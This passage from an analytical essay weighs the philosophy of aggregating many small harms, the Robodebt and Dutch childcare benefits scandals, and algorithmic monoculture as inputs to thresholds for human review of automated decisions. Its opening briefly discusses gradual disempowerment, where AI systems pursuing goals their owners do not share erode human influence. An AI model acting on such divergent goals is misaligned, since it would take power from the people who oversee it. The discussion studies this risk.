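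Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations. That study provides some data for the theory, but only on individual users' beliefs and choices. It did not measure whether people were losing influence over the economy or the state, and its authors describe Kulveit's scenario as more permanent and structural than anything they studied.

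Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. People strike, vote and pass laws when they feel threatened, and he expects such conflict to slow, divert or reverse the trends. This is a strong point against any forecast that only extends current trends. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account their resistance only leads governments to increase surveillance.

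*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, questions whether everyone would lose power. It argues that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the capital and could tax or spend what AI produced. A small elite would more likely end up with great power, unless the AI systems pursued goals their owners did not share. The notes estimate that disempowerment of all humans despite well-behaved AI is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That ratio is a guess. The ownership argument is still a real problem for the claim that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, though it is less reassuring for people who own little.

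In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison is imperfect, because power passed from aristocrats to other people, not to AI.

The notes also argue that gradual problems can wait, because people will understand them better and respond more effectively once they appear. That may hold for errors that merely add up, since the energy company can correct its software and refund its customers. But on X, turning off the algorithm for seven weeks did not measurably change the views of people who had already been using it.

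## Whether many small harms can outweigh a few large ones

The energy company's overcharged customers lose €3 million between them, but no single customer loses that much. Setting a threshold on total harm assumes that the sum matters morally. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and their views lead to different thresholds.

### Whether numbers count at all

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek says that if all six were strangers, he would toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50% chance of surviving. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

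Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David, the one who needs all of it, and thinks David may keep it. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only their own life. Taurek argues that a third party with no special obligations may do for David whatever David may do for himself, so nobody has a general duty to save the larger number. He takes the same view of pain. Many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone, so he compares what one person would suffer with what any other single person would suffer.

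In *Innumerate ethics*, Parfit (1978) identified the premise that a third party ought to do whatever the person at risk ought to do. This premise is easy to doubt, because people may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger's life on the grounds that the arm is theirs, but a bystander who saves someone else's arm and lets the stranger die gives up nothing. The point that nobody feels the total of many headaches is also weaker than it looks, because a second person's headache still hurts her, whoever else has one.

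T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a stronger case against adding up small harms. In its example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful shocks. Freeing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many millions are watching. He holds that a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people cannot pool their objections to it. Jones's objection to an hour of agony is therefore weighed against a single viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football.

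Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally serious harms. He argues that if a rescuer can save either one stranger or two, and treats the choice as if there were only one on each side, the second person's life has made no difference to the decision. He can therefore reject Taurek's coin toss without accepting that enough football viewers could outweigh Jones.

### From headaches to a death, in small steps

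Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. He reaches this conclusion through a chain of comparisons that most people accept one at a time. Enough headaches are worse than one mild ankle sprain, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on, up to the claim that enough mutilations are worse than one death.

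In a shortened version of the argument, one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive (it carries over from one comparison to the next), one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in the argument. Someone could hold that death is worse than any number of lesser harms, but Norcross replies that this person must then prefer the mutilation of everyone in the universe to a single death. It seems even less plausible to draw the line between lesser harms and hold, say, that one broken ankle is worse than any number of sprains.

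Denying transitivity also creates a problem. Norcross imagines a driver who must choose whether a runaway trolley causes one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs less bad than the headaches, and the headaches less bad than the death, every option is worse than one of the others and the driver has no acceptable choice. A regulator who ranked three AI systems this way could not say which most needed a human decision.

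The chain also has to reach headaches in a finite number of steps. If each step down were half the size of the one before, the chain could go on forever without reaching any harm less serious than, say, the loss of a limb. The familiar injuries Norcross uses make it plausible that the steps do reach headaches, but the principle that any harm can be outweighed by enough instances of a slightly lesser one does not guarantee it.

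Norcross adds that people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet most Americans don't think the country is obliged to impose one. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls this analogy dubious. One difference is that most drivers benefit from the higher limit and also run the extra risk, whereas in the headache case one person dies entirely for other people's relief.

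*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) gives a second argument, based on risk. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, because five of them would die on average. It also seems better for each person to run that risk than to have a headache all day. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches. This argument is harder to resist because it has only two steps, and people already accept a small risk of death to relieve a headache when they drive to the chemist for aspirin.

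### Counting only harms that are close enough

Many people accept that enough cases of paralysis outweigh one death but deny that any number of headaches could. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls the principle behind this view "Aggregate Relevant Claims". Each person who stands to lose something has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more help would improve their life and the worse off they would be without it. Claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim are excluded, and the rest are added up, with stronger claims given more weight.

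Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for when a claim is too weak to count against a stronger one. A person's claim counts if she would be permitted to save herself from the smaller harm instead of saving the stranger who stands to lose most. On this test, paraplegia counts against death, because people may save themselves from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result. Headaches don't count, however many there are, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

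Frances Kamm, an American philosopher whose work shaped this view, also excludes losses, such as a sore throat, that are so small that each person has a duty to bear them to save a life. But according to Voorhoeve's *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, she has argued elsewhere that curing even 10,000 people of paraplegia cannot take priority over saving one life. Voorhoeve finds this absurd as a rule for a health service. Two philosophers can therefore agree that only large enough harms can together outweigh a death, and still disagree about how large those harms must be.

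In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, 63.9% gave the middle view's answers on both paraplegia and headaches, while 4.1% would add up the harms in both cases and 31.2% in neither. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative. He also cites a 1990 ranking of public health treatments by cost-effectiveness, in which Oregon officials put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged, as the middle view would predict, though some critics may have thought the officials had undervalued a life.

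### Does the middle view contradict itself?

One objection is that an option a rescuer doesn't take can change whom he should save. Suppose he can save either 1,000 people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and the lost fingers together outweigh the paraplegia. Then he learns that he could instead save one person from death. A lost finger is too minor to count against a death, so he should now disregard the fingers and save the 1,000 people from paraplegia.

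Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. You may leave your spare room empty even though an asylum seeker needs it. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer leave it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker. The promise changes what you may do even if you are going to break it. Such a pattern can therefore be reasonable, but an authority's ranking of two systems could still change when somebody added a third.

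A more serious objection, due to Joe Horton, concerns series of choices. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives a version without any risk. Suppose a middle view prefers saving 20 arms to saving one life, and 20 fingers to one arm, but always prefers a life to fingers. A rescuer follows it for three days:

| Day | Saves | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
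| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each choice is correct on that view, but in total the rescuer has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers and given up two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers.

Wu replies that a series of permissible choices need not be permissible as a whole. Someone who can't rank coffee against tea may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. Neither choice is a mistake, but she ends up with the same two drinks and two dollars less than if she had chosen the other option each day. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, also accepts that the middle view cannot avoid reversals when separate choices are combined, but does not think these reversals are devastating.

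This concession matters a good deal for setting a threshold. In Horton's original case, you can cure a stranger's headache by imposing a tiny risk of death on someone else, say one in a billion. That seems fine, just as it is fine to drive out for aspirin. But if you do it a billion times, and the risks are linked so that one of them must come true, somebody will certainly die so that headaches can be cured. An assessor who holds the middle view could approve every decision separately and still reject the programme as a whole. Since an organisation usually approves software once for all the decisions it will take, it is better to assess the whole programme.

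### A thousand torturers and a thousand switches

Derek Parfit described a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that is even harder for separate assessment to handle. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and the victim cannot feel any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

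Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denies that such cases exist. He argues that if a thousand turns take a victim from mild pain to agony, some turn must make a difference that the victim can notice. Norcross makes a similar argument about a man whose electric shock rises through a thousand steps too small to feel. If the man compares each setting with zero, there must be a first setting at which he stops saying the two feel the same.

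Suppose ten of the thousand turns each cause a noticeable jump in pain. A torturer who doesn't know when his turn comes has a 1% chance of causing a jump in any one victim. Over a thousand victims, he can expect to cause ten jumps, as many as he caused when he had a victim to himself. On Kagan's account, that expected harm makes the act wrong.

Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that Kagan had not shown that at least one step must make the victim feel worse. A victim may change his answer between two settings that feel identical, because "worse" is vague and either answer is acceptable in that range. She later argued that an act can help bring about a harm even when it makes no difference by itself, and that this can be a reason against it.

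If Kagan is right, an assessor can give each decision a small expected harm and add up the harms. If Nefsky is right, each decision may make no difference by itself, so the total could be zero even though the victims are in agony. The assessor would then have to measure the harm from the whole programme directly.

### Ten homes and ten million phone calls

Suppose a benefits agency finds two faults in its software and can repair only one this month. The first will leave ten people without income for so long that they lose their homes. The second will make 10 million people each wait ten minutes longer on the phone.

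Someone who adds up all the harms must put a monetary value on each. If people would pay £1 each to avoid the wait, the second fault costs £10 million. The agency should then repair the phones unless each lost home counts as more than £1 million of harm. On the middle view, no caller may let a stranger lose a home to save ten minutes, so the waits count for nothing and the agency should repair the first fault, even if there were 10 billion callers. Taurek would probably agree, since no caller stands to lose anything comparable to a home, though he does not claim that a greater individual loss always creates a duty.

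The views diverge differently when the second fault is more serious:

| View | 10 million ten-minute waits | 10 million people lose a month's income | 10 million people lose their homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | Repair the phones | Repair the second fault | Repair the second fault |
| Middle view | Save the ten homes | Probably repair the second fault | Repair the second fault |
| Numbers don't count | Probably save the ten homes | Probably save the ten homes | Toss a coin |

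A public agency would find it very hard to defend tossing a coin between ten homes and 10 million. It would also find it hard to defend letting ten people lose their homes in order to shorten phone calls. The middle view therefore gives the most acceptable answers in this example, although its answers can conflict across a series of choices.

### What each view asks of a threshold

If harms are fully added up, the authority needs only one threshold. It multiplies the harm per person by the number of people, without the Dutch limit's extra penalty for large accidents, and requires a human decision when the total is above that threshold.

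The middle view needs a severity floor, a minimum effect on one person below which a harm is left out of the total. With a floor of £100 a year, the phone company's £24 overcharges would not count, however large their total, but the energy company's €150 errors would count in full. The floor has to apply to the programme's combined effect on each person, because a floor applied to each press of a button would exclude everything the torturers did.

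Voorhoeve's floor also rises with the strength of the strongest competing claim. A lost finger counts against paraplegia but not against death, so a law with one fixed floor can only approximate his view.

If the number of people harmed doesn't matter, the threshold for requiring a human decision has to depend on the effect on each person separately, much as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR. Such a threshold treats a formula that makes ten people lose their homes the same as one that makes 10 million people lose theirs.

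The case for a high floor is weaker for a consequence threshold than for a rescue, because requiring a human decision doesn't sacrifice anyone. Voorhoeve himself allows a health service to treat minor ailments when this takes nothing from patients who might die. Similarly, someone who thinks that no number of phone calls outweighs a lost home can still want an official to approve a change that would waste ten minutes for each of 10 million people. The review takes a few hours of the official's time. The conflict returns if the official also has to review suspended payments and doesn't have time for both.

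## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are two of the best-documented cases of a government wrongly demanding money back from people on benefits. In Australia, software raised most of the early debts without anyone looking at the case, while in the Netherlands officials made the decisions. Comparing them helps to show when a human decision would have prevented the harm, and which of today's thresholds would have required one.

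### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as they earn more. The tax office records what each employer paid them over a year or a period of employment. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, began a new scheme for comparing the two records.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved, describes how Robodebt worked. The software divided a person's annual income equally across 26 fortnights. If that share was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight, the department inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded repayment of part or all of that fortnight's benefit.

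Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The software divides the $26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns her $1,000 in each, including the 13 without work. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the software calculates that she should have received only $50 a fortnight and was overpaid by $450, or $5,850 in all. A 10% penalty brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

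The result depends on the dates that her employer gave the tax office. If the employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have assigned her $2,000 in each of those fortnights and nothing afterwards, and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period of work, according to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

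Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It produces errors for people who work irregular hours or only part of the year, who are also the most likely to need income support for a few months. An expert report to the Royal Commission found that students were badly placed too. Austaxpolicy explains that this is because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The errors therefore fell on these groups, and could affect the same person several years in a row.

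### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If the difference remained unexplained, the officer required the employer to provide more precise pay records. Officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

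Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax office's figure alone unless the person disproved it. The department no longer asked employers for records, so people had to find their own payslips from up to five years earlier. Its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

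The department also made it hard to reach an officer by deliberately leaving the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters, so that people would respond online. When the full online system began in September 2016, it sent about 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Many people never replied. Only about 40% made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had reason to expect averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. Some had logged in and confirmed their annual income because the figure was correct, without being warned that the software would spread that income over fortnights when they had earned nothing.

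### Who warned, and how it ended

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, identified the flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

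In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people. It also decided there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either official.

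Public criticism began within months of the full launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister about the averaging, the penalties and the difficulty of finding old pay records. News reports described false debts and a young man's suicide. The department paused the online system in January 2017. In April, however, the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

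Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside several debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised.

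The scheme ended because two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case. The government's Solicitor-General then advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt by itself, and the government settled the second case with a court declaration to the same effect. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts based on averages alone.

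### How many people and how much money

Counts of the people affected by Robodebt range from 125,000 to 526,000 because they measure different groups. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the Commission's figures of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. According to the Commission's overview, 381,000 people had repaid something and were due a refund. A figure of about 453,000 probably refers to the class action, since *Robodebt scandal* (The Nightly) puts its membership at about 450,000. About 125,000 people registered to share the latest settlement (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*).

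Robodebt involved about 1.15 million reviews, some of which found no debt. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission lists 220,439 in the first online phase, 681,292 in the next and 247,459 in the last. According to Austaxpolicy, the government had identified only 470,000 averaged debts in 2020. The later count of 794,000 debts is probably higher because officials were still going through old files.

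The sums need similar care:

| Sum (Australian dollars) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.7 billion | Savings that the government expected in 2015 from the whole package over five years |
| $971 million | Cost of setting up, running and winding back Robodebt |
| $565 million | The Royal Commission's net cost |
| $1.751 billion | Debts that the government refunded or cancelled |
| $746 million | The part of those debts that people had already paid |
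| $112 million | The first class-action settlement, approved in 2021 |
| $548.5 million | The second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026 |

Bill Shorten, the minister responsible at the time, read out the Commission's two cost figures when it reported in 2023. The difference between them, $406 million, is presumably what the scheme still saved. The second settlement consists of $475 million in compensation, an average of $3,800 for each registered claimant, plus up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

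The New Daily (2026) and Carney both put the total cost to the government at about $2.4 billion, the sum of the cancelled and refunded debts and the two settlements. The sum reaches that figure only if the $1.751 billion already includes the $746 million, although some summaries seem to treat them as separate. The total excludes the cost of running the scheme. It also overstates what the government lost, because it includes about $1 billion in cancelled debts that people had never paid, much of which was never owed.

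The first settlement paid only interest and legal costs. The court set it aside because the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice been told to repay more than $14,000, though the average debt was about $2,200.

### The Dutch case: people applying a harsh rule

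The Dutch government pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. For years, if a parent could not show that she had paid her full share of the bill, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance for that year.

Suppose a parent receives €10,000 towards a €12,000 childcare bill and must pay the other €2,000 herself, but can prove only €1,500 of that payment. A proportionate correction would reduce her allowance to match the €11,500 in proven payments, and she would owe about €417. Under the tax authority's rule, she would owe the full €10,000, or 24 times as much. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this rule until October 2019.

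To help choose which applications to check, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from earlier applications and scored new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

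Fraud teams also worked without the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped its customers' allowances as a group and asked the parents for evidence afterwards. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for treating 232 families too harshly. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising it to compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

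Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for the compensation. In early 2026 she announced that every parent who had applied had received a full assessment. The Dutch government's web page *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* states that about 69,000 people applied and that officials recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000 plus a refund of the money wrongly reclaimed, so the minimum payments alone total about €1.3 billion. About 7,400 parents were still contesting their assessment.

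In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents recognised as victims had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. Officials had recognised these parents on the assumption that the tax authority had stopped their allowance without sending a letter that would have let them respond. The authority did keep records of such letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate, but senior officials and politicians had blocked their use.

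The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but replied that nobody could tell how many parents had wrongly received compensation without reassessing every file. The 43,000 should therefore be read as the number of people officials recognised as victims, not as a reliable count of those harmed. If NRC is right, roughly 23,000 parents were still victims. The compensation scheme also shows that a bright-line rule can be too generous, because officials treated a missing letter as proof of unfair treatment without looking at the rest of the case.

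### Which rules would have required a human decision

None of the thresholds described earlier applied to Robodebt when it began. If Australia had had them, they would have given different answers:

| Rule | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes, before each debt, unless a law with safeguards authorised the software to decide | Officials already decided |
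| Canada's impact score | Uncertain, because it could land at Level II or Level III | Officials already decided |
| EU AI Act | No, because the formula is very probably not AI | Oversight of the risk model, but no human decision |

Robodebt most clearly meets the significance test in Article 22, because a demand for $2,200 changes what someone legally owes and is a serious loss for a person on income support. The department might have argued that the software only applied a rule chosen by staff, which the ICO does not regard as an automated decision. But the software also inferred how much each person had earned in a given fortnight, and nobody had checked the result. A regulator would probably have treated that inference as a decision.

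The department would have had a better argument under the exception for decisions authorised by law, because Australian social security law already allowed computers to make decisions. But that law would have lacked the safeguards the Court of Justice requires, since Robodebt offered people only an online form and, eventually, a tribunal.

Robodebt's score on Canada's questionnaire is harder to predict. The department might first have claimed the exclusion for systems that apply clear criteria from legislation, although no legislation provided for averaging on this scale. If an assessor rejected that claim and gave Robodebt 45 of the 60 points for decision and impact, it would need 42 of the other 109 points to reach Level III, where a person must make the final decision. It would earn points for using sensitive data about vulnerable people, but few for its algorithm, because dividing by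 26 is easy to explain. The department had not properly evaluated its pilots, so many honest answers would have been "unknown", and those earn the fewest points.

Even at Level II, though, an outside expert would have had to review the system, and anyone who has worked casual shifts could have spotted the flaw. A youth care home worker who rotated between day, afternoon and night shifts told senators that it was impossible to report their earnings accurately (Senate committee report, reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2022). The outside review might therefore have done more good than having a human approve each debt.

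All three tests largely miss the problem in the Dutch case. Reclaiming a year's allowance has an obvious legal effect, but officials made that decision, so Article 22 would not normally have applied. The SCHUFA judgment might have covered the risk score if staff nearly always followed it, but a high score usually led to a check. Under the AI Act the model would be high-risk, because it profiled people to assess their eligibility for a public benefit. Testing it for bias might have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, but would not have changed the rule that turned a €417 error into a €10,000 debt.

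### Would a human decision have helped?

In 2015, before Robodebt's online system opened, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases. Staff followed the same rule, using the tax office's figure to raise a debt when someone did not reply. The woman who worked from July to December would still have received a bill, even with a person handling her case.

An officer would have helped her only by asking the employer when she had worked, as officers did before 2015. At 20,000 files a year, investigating the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original plan would have taken about 43 years. The department would have had to hire many more staff or go back to investigating only the largest discrepancies. Requiring a properly informed human decision would therefore have protected people partly by making the scheme too slow and expensive to run at that scale.

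Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, blame the removal of human judgement from the process, and quote the Royal Commission's finding that nobody meaningfully intervened when the online system calculated debts and notified people. That explanation does not fully account for the Dutch case, where officials had authority over individual cases and used it to apply a rule that the courts supported. Human judgement protects people only if the person deciding can depart from the rule and has some reason to.

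On 25 March 2015, a Cabinet committee of ministers also approved Robodebt as a whole, within one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Officials expected the 866,857 reviews to save $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 each. Almost any threshold based on a programme's total effect would have sent that decision to ministers. But the document they relied on left out averaging and the legal advice against it, so their approval fell short of a human decision.

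A second decision in January 2017 could have prevented most of the harm. By then the department knew it had averaged the incomes of nearly 100,000 people, and newspapers were reporting false debts. About 81% of the reviews in the three online phases took place in the two phases that followed. A rule requiring ministers to reapprove the programme once complaints or successful appeals reached a certain level would have applied at the right time, but its success would still have depended on officials giving ministers the 2014 legal advice.

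### Whether dividing by 26 is artificial intelligence

Robodebt divided, compared and multiplied according to fixed instructions, so it very probably falls outside the EU's AI Act, as the benefits office's formula would. It would also fall outside a definition of AI used by an Australian Senate committee, which Carney quotes and which covers systems that generate predictions or decisions "without explicit programming". He considers it a stretch to call Robodebt even automated decision-making, because the department had mostly removed people from an existing process.

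There is a case for regulating learning systems more strictly than simple rules. Murray and colleagues point out that simple rules behave more predictably, so the harm from Robodebt was foreseeable from the start. An outsider who knew the formula could have found the mistake in minutes. But the department never explained its calculations in the debt notices, and the officials who understood them kept quiet or went unheard.

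If the department had instead trained a model to estimate which fortnights a person had worked, the system would have counted as AI, and reclaiming benefits is one of the high-risk uses in the Act. The model might well have made fewer errors than dividing by 26, but it would have been subject to far more duties. Article 22 avoids this problem because it depends far more on what the software does to a person than on how it calculates.

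### What Australia has done since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, agencies would tell people in plain language when software makes decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. It did not propose how serious the consequences must be before a person has to decide.

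In November 2023 the Australian government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. On automation, it promised to consider drafting a framework and setting up an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It has moved faster on budget procedure. The Royal Commission wanted every new budget proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include the legal advice. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process, which address how Cabinet came to approve Robodebt.

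Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the appeal decisions, tested the reforms with a thought experiment about a second Robodebt that was legal but just as inaccurate. He concludes that people could again adequately contest their own debts, but the public would still not learn how the system worked, and correcting one person's debt would not reliably lead to corrections for everyone else. The tribunal cases support his conclusion, since the department corrected individual debts and kept the formula. A second Robodebt would also lack the legal flaw that eventually gave the courts a reason to stop the first.

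Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, put forward a bill on automated decisions in 2026. Bills from outside the government seldom become law without its support, so the government's framework matters more for what agencies must do.

Australia has introduced a different kind of automated decision in aged care. An assessor interviews an older person and records the answers, and an assessment tool turns them into a level of support at home. When the government introduced the system, assessors could not override the result, even if they thought the tool had misjudged the person they had just met. The assessors therefore did not make the decision, and their involvement was not meaningful by the ICO's test. Like people with Robodebts, older people who received too little support had to start the correction themselves, in this case by asking for a review.

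## One model used by many organisations

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare checks each belonged to one government, so someone could have added up the harm. This is much harder when many organisations use the same model to make similar decisions. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, a term that also covers organisations using different models with the same weaknesses.

Suppose 1,000 people who could afford a loan apply to the same three lenders, and each lender's software wrongly refuses 50 of them, or 5%. If the lenders use unrelated models, the chance that all three refuse a given person is 5% × 5% × 5%, or one in 8,000, so almost everyone gets a loan somewhere. If they share one model and feed it the same data, all three refuse the same 50 people.

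Each lender's records show 50 errors in 1,000 decisions in both situations, so no lender could tell them apart from these alone. But the harm per error differs, because an applicant refused by one lender loses an afternoon, while an applicant refused by all three may lose a home. This difference depends on what the other lenders do, so a threshold on each decision or on each lender's programme would not account for it.

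### Errors that arrive together

Sharing a model also makes the total number of errors less predictable. Let *n* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that each is wrong, and *r* the correlation between any two errors. If *r* is 0, an error in one case reveals nothing about the others, and if it is 1, the decisions are all right or all wrong together. The expected number of errors is *n* × *p* whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures how widely the total can stray from that average, is:

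*variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]*

The part before the bracket is the variance of *n* unrelated decisions. The bracket accounts for the tendency of each decision to go wrong along with the other *n* − 1, so even a small correlation matters when there are many decisions.

For 1,000 decisions and a 5% error rate, the expected number of errors is 50. If errors are uncorrelated, the variance is 47.5 and the standard deviation (its square root) is about 7, so the total will usually fall between 36 and 64. With a correlation of 0.1, the bracketed term is 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to about 69. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 23, more than three times its value without correlation.

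A standard deviation of 69 around an average of 50 means that most years have fewer errors than average and a few have far more. For example, a shared model might misjudge 3.4% of cases in nineteen years out of twenty, making about 34 errors a year. In the twentieth year, perhaps because a recession has made its training data a poor guide, it might misjudge 35% and make about 350 errors. The average is then 50 errors a year, with a correlation of 0.1. An ombudsman with enough staff for 100 complaints a year could easily handle the errors if they were unrelated, but not the 350 in the bad year.

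If 100 lenders each took ten of these decisions, each would expect half an error a year whether or not their errors were correlated. An expected-harm threshold would also give the same answer in both cases, even for all the lenders together. The Dutch limit for chemical plants would distinguish the two cases, because it penalises rare events that harm many people at once.

### When a better algorithm leaves employers worse off

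Sharing a model can also lower the average quality of decisions, even in a normal year. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both employers, but neither can observe it. An employer can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

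Take three candidates who would be worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to whoever hired them. In one of the ranking models that the paper uses, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Say that each wrong pair makes a ranking 2 times less likely for a recruiter and 2.2 times less likely for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. An employer's average gain is:

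| | Other employer uses its recruiter | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own recruiter | £12,415 | £12,271 |
| Uses the algorithm | £12,815 | £12,388 |

Each employer gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gains £12,388, £27 less than if both had kept their recruiters. Two recruiters rank candidates separately, so one may spot a good candidate the other overlooked, but if both employers use the algorithm and it puts the best candidate last, neither hires her. This happens 12.4% of the time, while two recruiters both miss her 11.6% of the time.

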